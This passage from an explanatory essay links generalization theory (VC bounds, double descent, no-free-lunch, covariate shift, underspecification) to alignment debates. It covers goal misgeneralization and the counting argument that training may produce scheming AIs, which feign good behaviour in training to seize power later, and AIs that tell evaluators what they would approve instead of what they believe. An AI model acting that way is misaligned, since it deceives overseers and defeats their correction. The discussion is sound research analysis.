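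This system is an agent with a goal, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The argument appeared thirteen years before Langosco and colleagues' paper and anticipates much of goal misgeneralization. But while the coin agent's reward was correct, the reward in Hibbard's design would come from the faulty recognition of happiness, so an agent that learned perfectly from it would still pursue the wrong thing.

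Hibbard objected that the tank analogy doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general. In a later version of his proposal, people's expressions of agreement would also help train the AI to recognize happiness. Continuing correction of this kind would help with mistakes that people notice in time, but much less if the AI behaved well until it was too powerful for anyone to correct.

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story, even as a warning. In his view, it exaggerates how often biased data ruin a system, and it makes AI look like a toy that fails in obvious and amusing ways. He worries more about systems that successfully optimize the wrong objective. In one of his examples, the owner of a robot vacuum rewarded it for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backward, because it had no bumpers on the back. Better data would not have helped,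 and a better learning method might have found the trick sooner. Errors from biased data, by contrast, tend to get corrected, because each mistake can become a new training example.

He is right that the tank network is a poor model of a dangerous AI, but his contrast between biased data and wrong objectives leaves out goal misgeneralization, which has features of both. The training situations fail to separate the intended rule from another one, as the tank photographs did, and a capable system ends up pursuing something its designers didn't want, as it would with a wrong objective. The problem persists unless someone notices it and trains the system further. The penalties the sphere-visiting agent received did not correct it, because its training had ended.

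Branwen comes close to this possibility when he writes that reinforcement learning rewards good behavior whether or not the agent's reasons for it are good. He was making a point about badly chosen rewards, but it applies equally to correct ones, such as the reward for reaching the coin.

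## Overfitting and the counting argument

A learner that overfits has learned accidental patterns in its training sample, so it does worse on new cases from the same source, whereas a shortcut still works on them. The usual statistical explanation is that the learner had too many rules to choose from. Alignment researchers have used similar reasoning about goals to argue that advanced AI systems may deceive their developers.

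### Fitting by accident

Suppose someone flips a coin ten times and wants a rule that predicts the results. A single random rule has 1 chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right. With ten random rules, the chance that at least one fits is about 1%. With 1,024 rules it is about 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%. A rule that fits will still get only about half of the next flips right, because it matched the first ten by chance, and a chance match is likely when so many rules are tried.

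Most learners choose from an infinite set of rules, such as all the straight lines in a plane, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured the richness of a set by what it can fit. The VC dimension of a set of rules, written h, is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the rules can label them in every possible way.

Consider rules that draw a line and answer yes on one side and no on the other. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labelings, and some line produces each of them. No arrangement of four points allows this:

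- If the points form a quadrilateral, give opposite corners the same label and neighboring corners different ones. This is the "exclusive or" problem that defeated the perceptron.
- If one point is inside the triangle formed by the others, give it a different label from theirs.
- If three points are in a row, give the middle one a different label from its neighbors.

The VC dimension of lines in a plane is therefore 3. Fitting a line to three examples is no evidence of a real pattern, since some line would have fitted them whatever their labels were, but fitting one to 10,000 examples is strong evidence.

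The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of adjustable parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have only one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension, because α can make the curve oscillate as fast as necessary.

### A guarantee and its main assumption

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a small VC dimension protects a learner from overfitting. In a standard version of their result, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the set satisfies

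gap ≤ √((h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n)

The gap is the rule's error rate on new cases minus its error rate on the training sample, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the sample is unrepresentative.

Let h be 1,000 and δ be 0.05. With 10,000 examples, ln(2n/h) is about 3.0 and ln(4/δ) is about 4.4, so the fraction is about 4,000/10,000 and its square root is about 0.63. A rule that makes no errors on the training examples could still be wrong on 63% of new cases, which is worse than guessing between yes and no. With 1,000,000 examples, the bound falls to about 0.09.

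| VC dimension | Bound with 10,000 examples | Bound with 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 1.30 | 0.25 |

A bound above 1 guarantees nothing, because no error rate can exceed 1. Practitioners seldom calculated these bounds, which allow for the worst case and are usually very loose. But the theory justified two common habits. One was restricting a learner to a simple set of rules. The other, called regularization, was penalizing complicated rules so that the learner would choose a simpler rule even if it made a few training errors.

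The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the training examples, so Langosco and colleagues' coin agent could have satisfied it perfectly. Training on a million more levels with the coin at the end would tighten the bound, but we still couldn't tell which goal the agent had learned.

### Bias and variance

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied a related statistical account to neural networks. Imagine many copies of a learner, each trained on a different sample from the same source. Bias is the distance between their average prediction and the truth, and variance measures how much their predictions differ from one another. Leaving aside noise in the data,

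average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A rigid learner that predicts 7 whatever its sample contains has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its average squared error is 9. A flexible learner that predicts 6 from half of the samples and 14 from the other half has no bias, but its variance is 16, so its error is also 16. A learner that predicts 8 or 10 equally often has a bias of 1 and a variance of 1, so its error is 2.

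Geman and colleagues argued that an incorrect model leads to high bias, while a learner that starts with no model has high variance and needs very large samples. They judged the networks of their day "largely inadequate" for hard problems. They thought the fundamental difficulty was representation, not learning, and that designers would have to build in much of what a network needed. Convolutional networks, which reuse weights across a picture, already had some built-in structure. Language models have few built-in assumptions about grammar or the world, but they train on very large samples.

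### Networks that memorize random labels

Deep learning networks often have many more parameters than training examples, so by the statistical account they should overfit badly without strong regularization. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this account with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. They gave each training picture a random label, so a frog might be labeled a truck. Because the labels were now unrelated to the pictures, a network could fit them only by memorization.

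Standard networks fitted the random labels perfectly, with the same training settings as before. Their error rate on new pictures was 90%, the same as random guessing among ten categories. When trained on the true labels, the same networks made few errors on either the training pictures or new ones.

Ordinary training reached rules that fitted random labels, so the capacity explanation cannot be defended by arguing that training reaches only a small part of what a network can represent and that its effective capacity is therefore low. If a network can fit every labeling of its n training examples, h is at least n. At h = n, the bound is about 1.3 however large n becomes.

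Regularization didn't explain the results either. Without any regularizers, the networks did slightly worse on new images but still did well. They could also usually fit random labels closely even when regularizers were used.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why a better bound of the same kind still couldn't account for a network that fits noisy data perfectly and predicts well. Suppose the data are noisy enough that even the best possible rule errs on 10% of fresh cases. A network with no training errors then has a gap of at least 0.1 between its training error and its error on fresh cases, and more data can't bring the gap below that. A guarantee that the gap shrinks toward zero must therefore exclude such a network, even if it predicts almost as well as the best rule.

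This is consistent with the theorems. A learner must have limited capacity to carry a guarantee that holds for any source of data, but a learner without that guarantee can still do well on the data it is given. Many people had taken the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure, and deep learning showed they were wrong.

### Double descent

The older theory also predicted that a learner's error on fresh cases would follow a U-shaped curve as its capacity increased. Error should first fall, because the learner can represent more real patterns, and then rise, because it fits more accidental patterns in its training data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, showed that error can peak around the point where the learner has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly, then fall again, sometimes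 below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern "double descent" and found it in neural networks and several other kinds of learner. The basic effect was not new, since *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists related work going back to 1989.

One explanation for the peak is that a learner with barely enough capacity to fit the training data exactly can represent almost no rules that do so, and the ones it can represent are contorted. A larger learner can represent many exact fits, including smoother ones. This explains how more capacity could help, but only if training tends to produce the smoother fits.

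Double descent also doesn't prove that variance falls as networks grow. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that total error can fall while variance rises, if bias falls faster, so researchers have to measure the two separately. Other critics have argued that for some learners, though not for deep networks, a better measure of capacity turns the double descent curve back into a U-shaped one.

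### Simplicity in place of capacity

Current theories explain generalization by a preference among the rules that fit the training data, rather than by the number of those rules. They propose that training tends to find a simple one. For some simple learners, this is a theorem. Suppose a rule multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and its only training example is that inputs of 1 and 1 should give 2. Weights of 2 and 0 fit the example, as do 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If both weights start at 0, it changes them equally and stops at 1 and 1, which is the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

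But if only the first input matters, the correct weights are 2 and 0, and the "simplest" fit will be wrong about almost every new case. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this is the gap in the newer explanations. The older theory proved that a simple set of rules generalizes reliably, without assuming that the world is simple. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of individual rules, which no theorem connects to success on new cases. The simplicity of a rule also depends on the language used, since a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. A preference for simple rules may still explain why deep learning works, but only with the further assumption that the preference suits the world.

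### The counting argument for scheming

Alignment researchers have their own argument from the number of available options. It concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later for goals of its own. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization in general. The coin agent had an unintended goal, but it was not pretending to have another one. Carlsmith's version of the argument assumes a capable AI that pursues goals and knows it is in training:

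1. To do well in training without scheming, the AI needs a fairly specific goal. If it receives reward for gold coins, it has to want gold coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can want almost anything, as long as the goal extends beyond the current episode of training and good behavior now seems likely to serve it later. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time would collect the coins, and so would one that wants staples.
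3. There are therefore more possible schemers that do well in training than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The second premise may not hold, because training continues to adjust the AI's weights after it starts to scheme, and this may change its goal anyway. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps rewiring your brain to make you better at stacking. By the end, you might no longer care about the charity. If an AI expects its own goal to change in this way, it has less reason to scheme.

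Carlsmith also doubts the step from the third premise to the conclusion, because it ignores how strongly training selects among models. People build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Carlsmith calculates that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, 100 extra training steps would be enough to overcome that ratio if each step could halve the remaining possibilities. A large training run may have a million steps.

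He therefore gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well, so one should take the possibility seriously unless there is good reason to think training will avoid them. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers train such AI systems with ordinary methods, and admitted that this was a gut estimate.

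Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had given a more pessimistic version in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He compared AI systems that do what their designers want with people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he fears what will happen if he doesn't. Only one set of values fits Christ. Several Luthers are possible, because they can identify and read the Bible in slightly different ways. There are far more possible Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal.

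Hubinger then restated the argument in terms of simplicity. A Christ needs a full description of what the designers want, which may be very long, while a Pascal needs only the shortest description of some long-term goal. But a Pascal has to work out at every step what good behavior would be, so a training process that favors fast computation would count against scheming.

Hubinger used double descent to argue that this wouldn't help much. The smallest network that fits its training data tends to have the worst error on fresh cases. He took this as evidence that a preference for less computation generalizes badly, because real data follow simple patterns rather than patterns that are quick to compute. His borrowing from research on overfitting is documented, but the evidence is indirect. A network's size limits how much it can store as well as how much it can compute, so the peak in error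 may have little to do with speed. His claim about real data is also the kind of assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues say the new theories leave unproved.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied to the counting argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In the parody, a network that generalizes has to follow a fairly specific rule, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on new cases. More networks therefore overfit than generalize, so training should produce one that overfits.

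They illustrated this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Counting 0 to 9,999 as four-digit numbers, there are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to answer every problem while getting the 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways give random answers to the other problems, but the network learned to add numbers it had never seen.

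Networks can represent rules that fit the training data but fail on fresh cases. Other researchers had deliberately trained networks to do this, and these networks scored nearly perfectly on their training data but little better than chance on everything else. Ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5% accuracy on fresh cases. Training therefore avoids the bad networks, even though their weights are often close to those of the good ones.

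Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favor one. The results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if the only two possibilities are that an event happens or that it doesn't, the principle gives any event a probability of 50%. Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a separate goal for training to fill in at random. In their view, training shapes behavior, and a goal is only a way for observers to summarize that behavior. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

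The parody is a strong objection to the strict counting argument, which Carlsmith had already declined to endorse. It is weaker against the claim that scheming is a serious possibility. Overfitting causes errors on held-back cases, so developers can detect it and know that it is usually mild. A schemer would do well on those cases too, at least until it saw a chance to gain power. Deep learning's success on ordinary tests therefore shows that training is far from a random choice, but it doesn't show whether training favors honest models over schemers. Belrose and Pope need evidence that it does to support their estimate of 0.1%. They suggest, for example, that networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change gradually, which would make a sudden betrayal less likely, but this is a brief conjecture about systems much more complex than those in the experiments.

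### Counting programs instead of rules

Hubinger and others replied that the parody wrongly counts each rule once, although a network can implement the same rule with many different settings of its weights, and simple rules have more such settings.

Suppose a program has 20 bits of memory, and the training data are a few points on a line. A program that computes the line needs 6 bits, and the other 14 can have any value without affecting its answers. A program that memorizes the points needs 15 bits, and the remaining 5 determine its answers to new cases.

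| | Different rules | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the line | 1 | 2¹⁴ = 16,384 |
| Memorizes the points | 2⁵ = 32 | 2⁵ = 32 |

The ratio is 32 to 1 in favor of memorization if we count rules, but 512 to 1 in favor of the line if we count programs. Counting programs therefore leads us to expect that a network will generalize, so the parody's absurd conclusion no longer follows.

Some experiments suggest that this is a reasonable picture of training. Hubinger's talk describes research by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with a process that repeatedly sets a network's weights at random until the network fits the data. The two methods were about equally likely to arrive at any particular rule. If that holds for large models, the likely outcome of training is roughly the rule that the largest share of possible weight settings produces.

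Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A specification that leaves the goal to be filled in at random by leftover bits is shorter than one that names helpfulness. Many different goals fit the shorter specification, so both counting and simplicity favor it. He granted that deception requires extra computation, but thought that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous would be capable of it anyway.

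This reply saves counting as a method, but it makes the case for scheming depend on quantities that nobody has measured. In the example of the line, the number of bits each program needs was stipulated. For a large language model, no one knows what share of the possible weights produces honest versions and what share produces scheming ones. The difference may be small. Carlsmith points out that any capable model must already understand what its designers want, so an honest goal needs extra capacity only to make that understanding guide the model's actions. Even if the model could not reuse that understanding, he estimates that a concept like honesty would take up at most a millionth of the capacity of a model with a trillion parameters.

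### The dispute in 2026

The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) returned to the principle of indifference with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle, and then draw a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the meaning of "random":

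- If it means joining two random points on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If it means choosing a random distance from the center, the probability is 1/2.
- If it means choosing a random midpoint inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Similarly, the post argues that the share of friendly goals among all possible goals depends on how one describes goals, and that there is no correct description without knowledge of how training selects goals.

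A commenter objected that the choice of description hardly matters in this case. If one set the weights of an enormous network at random and kept only the superintelligent results, very few of them would be friendly, and any distribution that made friendly ones common would need a lot of specific information. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Very few of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution gives intelligent animals legs quite reliably. Training may or may not favor friendliness in the same way.

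The author and the commenter agreed on more than this exchange suggests. The author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, though weaker evidence the less they reflect how training works. The commenter accepted that the main task is to find out how training changes the odds. They still disagree about what to assume until someone does that. The commenter thinks safety is the exceptional outcome and needs a specific explanation, while the author thinks nobody yet knows enough to treat either outcome as the default.

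## Underdetermination, inductive bias and distribution shift

Both sides of the dispute over counting accept that many different goals can fit the same training. This is an example of underdetermination, in which the available data fit several rules that disagree on new cases. Philosophers discussed underdetermination long before it became a practical problem for machine learning.

### Green and grue

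In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why some observations support a general rule and others don't. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to think all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think the other men are too. The two inferences have the same form, so their form can't explain why only the first is good.

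Goodman made the problem harder with "grue", an invented word much like Fodor's "fridgeon". Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t, so no emerald has to change color to be grue. A gemologist's notes from before t fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colors for any emerald first examined after t.

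The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. Let "bleen" cover blue things examined before t and green things not examined before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to mention a time to define "green", as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen".

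Knowledge from outside the example may give people a good reason to prefer "green". Green things reflect light of certain wavelengths, and a speaker of the other language would have to redefine wavelengths, pigments and much of physics to keep the two descriptions equally simple. A learner that had only the gemologist's notes couldn't use this reason, because it depends on a great deal of knowledge that the notes don't contain.

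Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose, and Goodman didn't think anyone could give a deeper justification. A new neural network has no past predictions, so its preference has to come from its design or training.

### Counting the rules that remain

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the problem with bowls of oatmeal, for which the possible rules can be counted. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives eight kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

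Suppose someone tastes five kinds. The two hot bowls that don't smell are tasty. Three cold bowls are not: a bright one without a smell, a dull one without a smell, and a dull one with a smell. Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so the five labels reduce 256 rules to 8. The table lists these eight rules and their predictions about the untasted kinds, all of which smell.

| A bowl is tasty if it is... | Hot, bright | Hot, dull | Cold, bright |
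|---|---|---|---|
| hot | Yes | Yes | No |
| hot and not smelly | No | No | No |
| hot, unless it is dull and smelly | Yes | No | No |
| hot, unless it is bright and smelly | No | Yes | No |
| hot, or bright and smelly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| hot and not smelly, or bright and smelly | Yes | No | Yes |
| hot and not smelly, or cold, bright and smelly | No | No | Yes |
| hot and not smelly, or smelly and either hot or bright but not both | No | Yes | Yes |

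In every column, four rules predict a tasty bowl and four predict the opposite. Tasting a sixth kind would leave four rules, which would again split evenly on each of the two remaining kinds. The only way to eliminate all the wrong rules is to taste every kind of bowl, and with 30 yes-or-no features there would be more than a billion kinds.

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner that considers every possible rule and prefers none can't classify anything it hasn't already seen. It needs a bias, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins later quoted this definition and broadened it. Researchers now usually call it inductive bias, to distinguish it from prejudice and from the statistical bias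 that Geman and colleagues measured.

A learner with a strong bias might consider only rules that use a single feature. Only one of these six rules, "hot", fits the five bowls, so the learner can make a prediction about every bowl. But if the truth is "hot and not smelly", it will be wrong about two of the three remaining kinds. The bias lets the learner generalize, and it also determines which mistakes the learner makes.

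Mitchell listed several legitimate sources of bias, including facts about the subject, a preference for simplicity, and knowledge of the rule's intended use. The examples don't include the intended use, but it can favor one rule over another that fits them equally well. A rule for picking edible mushrooms, for example, should reject doubtful ones.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert generalized the even split into a theorem. He proved that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods have the same average error on cases outside their training data. Suppose each of the eight remaining rules is equally likely to be true, and a learner makes a prediction about each of the three untasted kinds. Whatever it predicts, it will make no errors under one rule, one error under three rules, two errors under another three, and three errors under the last. On average, it will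 be wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing. The same calculation works for any number of features.

Cross-validation is the common practice of holding back some data, testing several learning methods on it and choosing the one with the fewest errors. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares this with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method with the most errors. Averaged over all possible problems, the two practices work equally well.

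The standard objection is that the average assumes the conclusion. If all 256 rules are equally likely, the label of an untasted bowl is effectively a coin flip, independent of the other labels. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that learning is impossible in such a world. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption "misguided". *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some methods do better than others if simpler problems are more likely, with simplicity defined by the length of computer programs.

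Wolpert answers part of this by saying that he uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and isn't advocating it as a description of the world. He adds that showing the world isn't uniform doesn't help anyone choose a method, because a non-uniform world might not suit the method they prefer. They would need to show that their method suits the world they are in. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Wolpert argued in his 1990s papers that uniform averages have a special status, and the two reply that he never justified this.

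They do accept a weaker theorem that needs no averaging: for any method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's 2014 textbook contains a version of it. This theorem is enough to support Mitchell's point that every learner needs a bias, without implying the implausible conclusion that all biases are equally good.

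Sterkenburg and Grünwald also explain how the theorem can be compatible with the guarantees of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Many standard methods need two inputs, the data and a chosen set of candidate rules. The guarantees justify picking the rule in that set with the fewest training errors rather than the one with the most, but they can't show that the set contains a good rule.

### When the proportions change

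The gemologist has no emeralds from after time t. A milder problem arises when the training data include every kind of case but in the wrong proportions. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analyzed this situation in 2000 and called it covariate shift. The frequencies of the inputs change between training and use, but the right answer for each input stays the same. Covariate shift is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is used in later.

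Shimodaira's remedy was to give each training example a weight:

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

Here p_train(x) is how often input x occurs in the training data, and p_test(x) is how often it occurs in use. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will need a second operation. Young patients make up 80% of its training records but only 20% of the patients it will treat next year. Each young patient's record gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each old patient's record gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The hospital is choosing between two rules:

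| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on young patients | 5% | 15% |
| Error on old patients | 40% | 20% |
| Average error in the training records | 12% | 16% |
| Average error after weighting | 33% | 19% |

Without weights, the hospital would choose rule A. The weighted averages equal the errors that the two rules would make next year, so the hospital can already see that rule B is better.

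The drawback of weighting is that the predictions now depend mostly on a small group. With 100 training records, the 20 old patients carry 80% of the total weight, and by a standard formula the weighted sample is only about as informative as 31 ordinary records. Shimodaira therefore suggested a compromise for small samples, raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. He also showed that weighting is useful mainly when none of the candidate rules is right about everyone. If one is, ordinary training will find it given enough data, and the weights only add noise.

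The method fails if a kind of case never occurs in training. If the records include no children, p_train is 0 for children, so computing the weight would require dividing by zero, and there is no child's record to weight anyway. Weighting also can't separate the eight remaining rules in the oatmeal example, because they all make zero errors on the five bowls, and zero times any weight is still zero. This matters for deep learning because large networks often fit their training data perfectly. In 2019 Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that weights influenced such networks early in training, but that the effect mostly faded as training continued.

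Shai Ben-David and several colleagues proved a more general result between 2006 and 2010. It puts an upper limit on a rule's error in a new setting, which is the sum of three quantities:

- the rule's error in the old setting;
- a measure of how much the two settings differ;
- the lowest combined error that any single candidate rule achieves across the two settings.

The measure of the difference is the largest change, from one setting to the other, in how often two candidate rules disagree. It ignores changes that don't affect the candidates, and it can be estimated without right answers from the new setting. Estimating the third quantity requires those answers, so someone who has none must assume that it's small.

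The bound is too weak to be useful when applied loosely to the coin agent. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" never disagreed in training but almost always disagree once the coin moves. The measured difference is therefore close to 1, and the bound allows almost any error rate. This means that success in training doesn't guarantee success after the coin moves, though the bound doesn't predict failure either.

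### Fifty copies of one network

If several rules fit the training data, small accidents might determine which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this on systems close to those in practical use in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

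D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from failures in which the training data actually favor the wrong rule. For example, doctors draw on the skin around growths they suspect are cancerous, and one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink. The ink reflects what the doctor knew, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse in training. In an underspecified case, the intended rule would have scored just as well, but the network didn't learn it. They reasoned that if the data always caused the failure, models trained in the same way should all have the same defects.

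Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Epidemiologists can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. But at the peak, about 30% of the population would be infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second. More precise early counts wouldn't help, so epidemiologists use other information, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

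In the main image experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random details of training, such as the starting weights. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs and on badly degraded ones.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
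| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Too bright | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. Copies one standard deviation above and below the average would get about 22% and 17% of the pixelated photographs right. A developer couldn't have used the ordinary scores to choose a copy, because they didn't reliably predict which copies would do better on pixelated photographs. A larger network with much more varied earlier training was far more accurate on the pixelated photographs, but its copies still differed more on them than on ordinary ones.

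Reliance on a shortcut can also depend on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the correlation between the models' judgments and human judgments was always between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model treated "a doctor" as more similar to "a man" than to "a woman", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

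These networks are old and small by current standards, and the tests measured accuracy, not goals. But the experiment shows that underdetermination arises in ordinary training as well as in philosophers' examples like "grue". Training allowed differences that would matter to a user, and the standard test didn't detect them.

### Uptake in alignment

Alignment researchers took the vocabulary of distribution shift directly from statistics and machine learning. Amodei and colleagues listed "distributional shift" among their concrete problems in 2016. They described the covariate shift assumption and the weighting method by name, and warned that the weights become unreliable unless the two settings are similar.

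The examples of distribution shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly concern competence. A cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen one. The paper focuses particularly on systems that perform badly while remaining confident, which is close to McCarthy's complaint that expert systems don't recognize their limits. It argues for systems that notice unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously. This could also help when a system has learned the wrong goal, but only if the system treats the situation as unfamiliar in the relevant respect.

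Underdetermination also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out people's goals from their behavior. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many reward functions fit any given behavior. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every action is then equally good. Doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are best, but other differences between reward functions can lead to different choices in new situations. For example, if a woman visits the same café every day, an observer can't tell whether she goes for the coffee or the barista's company until the barista changes jobs.

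Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that observing someone in new situations isn't always enough to work out what they want. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. If an observer makes no assumption about how rational the player is, both explanations will fit any number of further games. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "no free lunch" result, after Wolpert's theorem. They also showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

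### Goal-environment ambiguity

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines underdetermined goals. The paper studies how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021.

In one of their examples, developers train an AI to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's labels as feedback. Every training label is right. The AI might learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies get full reward in training, but they give different answers when the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

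Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are best for both. This is goal-environment ambiguity. They call the goals substantially divergent if there is some other situation in which every policy that is best for the unintended goal is very bad for the intended one. From these definitions they prove a general result about goal misgeneralization:

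1. Suppose training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one.
2. Imagine an agent that pursues the unintended goal perfectly in every situation.
3. Because of the ambiguity, this agent also behaves perfectly by the standard of the intended goal throughout training.
4. If the training method might produce any agent that behaves perfectly in training, it might produce this one.
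5. In the situation where the goals diverge, the agent remains capable but does very badly at what its developers wanted.

They then apply the result to honesty. If the person or system evaluating the AI's answers makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training might produce an AI that gives the answers the evaluator would approve instead of the ones it believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI could learn to predict, every AI that is optimal by that feedback will repeat them. In the terms used here, this second case is misspecification, because the feedback itself is wrong.

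The proofs assume that the AI and its developers think about the world in terms of the same variables, that the AI is not mistaken about what it observes, and that the questions ask for the value of some variable, such as whether a piece of code is correct. The result about learnable mistakes also assumes that the AI's answers affect the world only through its reward.

The most important assumption is that the training method is "indifferent" between agents that do perfectly in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. The abstract leaves out this assumption and claims that no feedback-based method that depends only on behavior could produce an honest AI with certainty. The theorem doesn't show this, because it doesn't cover methods that the developers know are strongly biased toward honest agents. Such a method might produce an honest agent every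 time, even if its feedback depended only on behavior.

Indifference plays a similar role to Wolpert's uniform average, since both assume that nothing favors one fitting rule over another. Indifference is the weaker assumption, because it requires only that the bad outcome be possible, not that it be as likely as the good one. Friedl and colleagues therefore prove only that training may produce the wrong goal, and they give no probability.

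They cite Langosco et al. and Shah et al. for the idea of goal misgeneralization, but not Goodman, Mitchell or Wolpert. Their argument has the same structure as Goodman's, though there is no evidence that it came from him. The code in training corresponds to the emeralds examined before t, and "what the engineer would say" corresponds to "grue".

### Which rule a learner picks

Underdetermination explains more about goal misgeneralization than any of the earlier theories. It applies even when the agent is competent, the reward is correct and the training sample is large. It also explains why a system can pass every test its developers draw from the same distribution as the training data.

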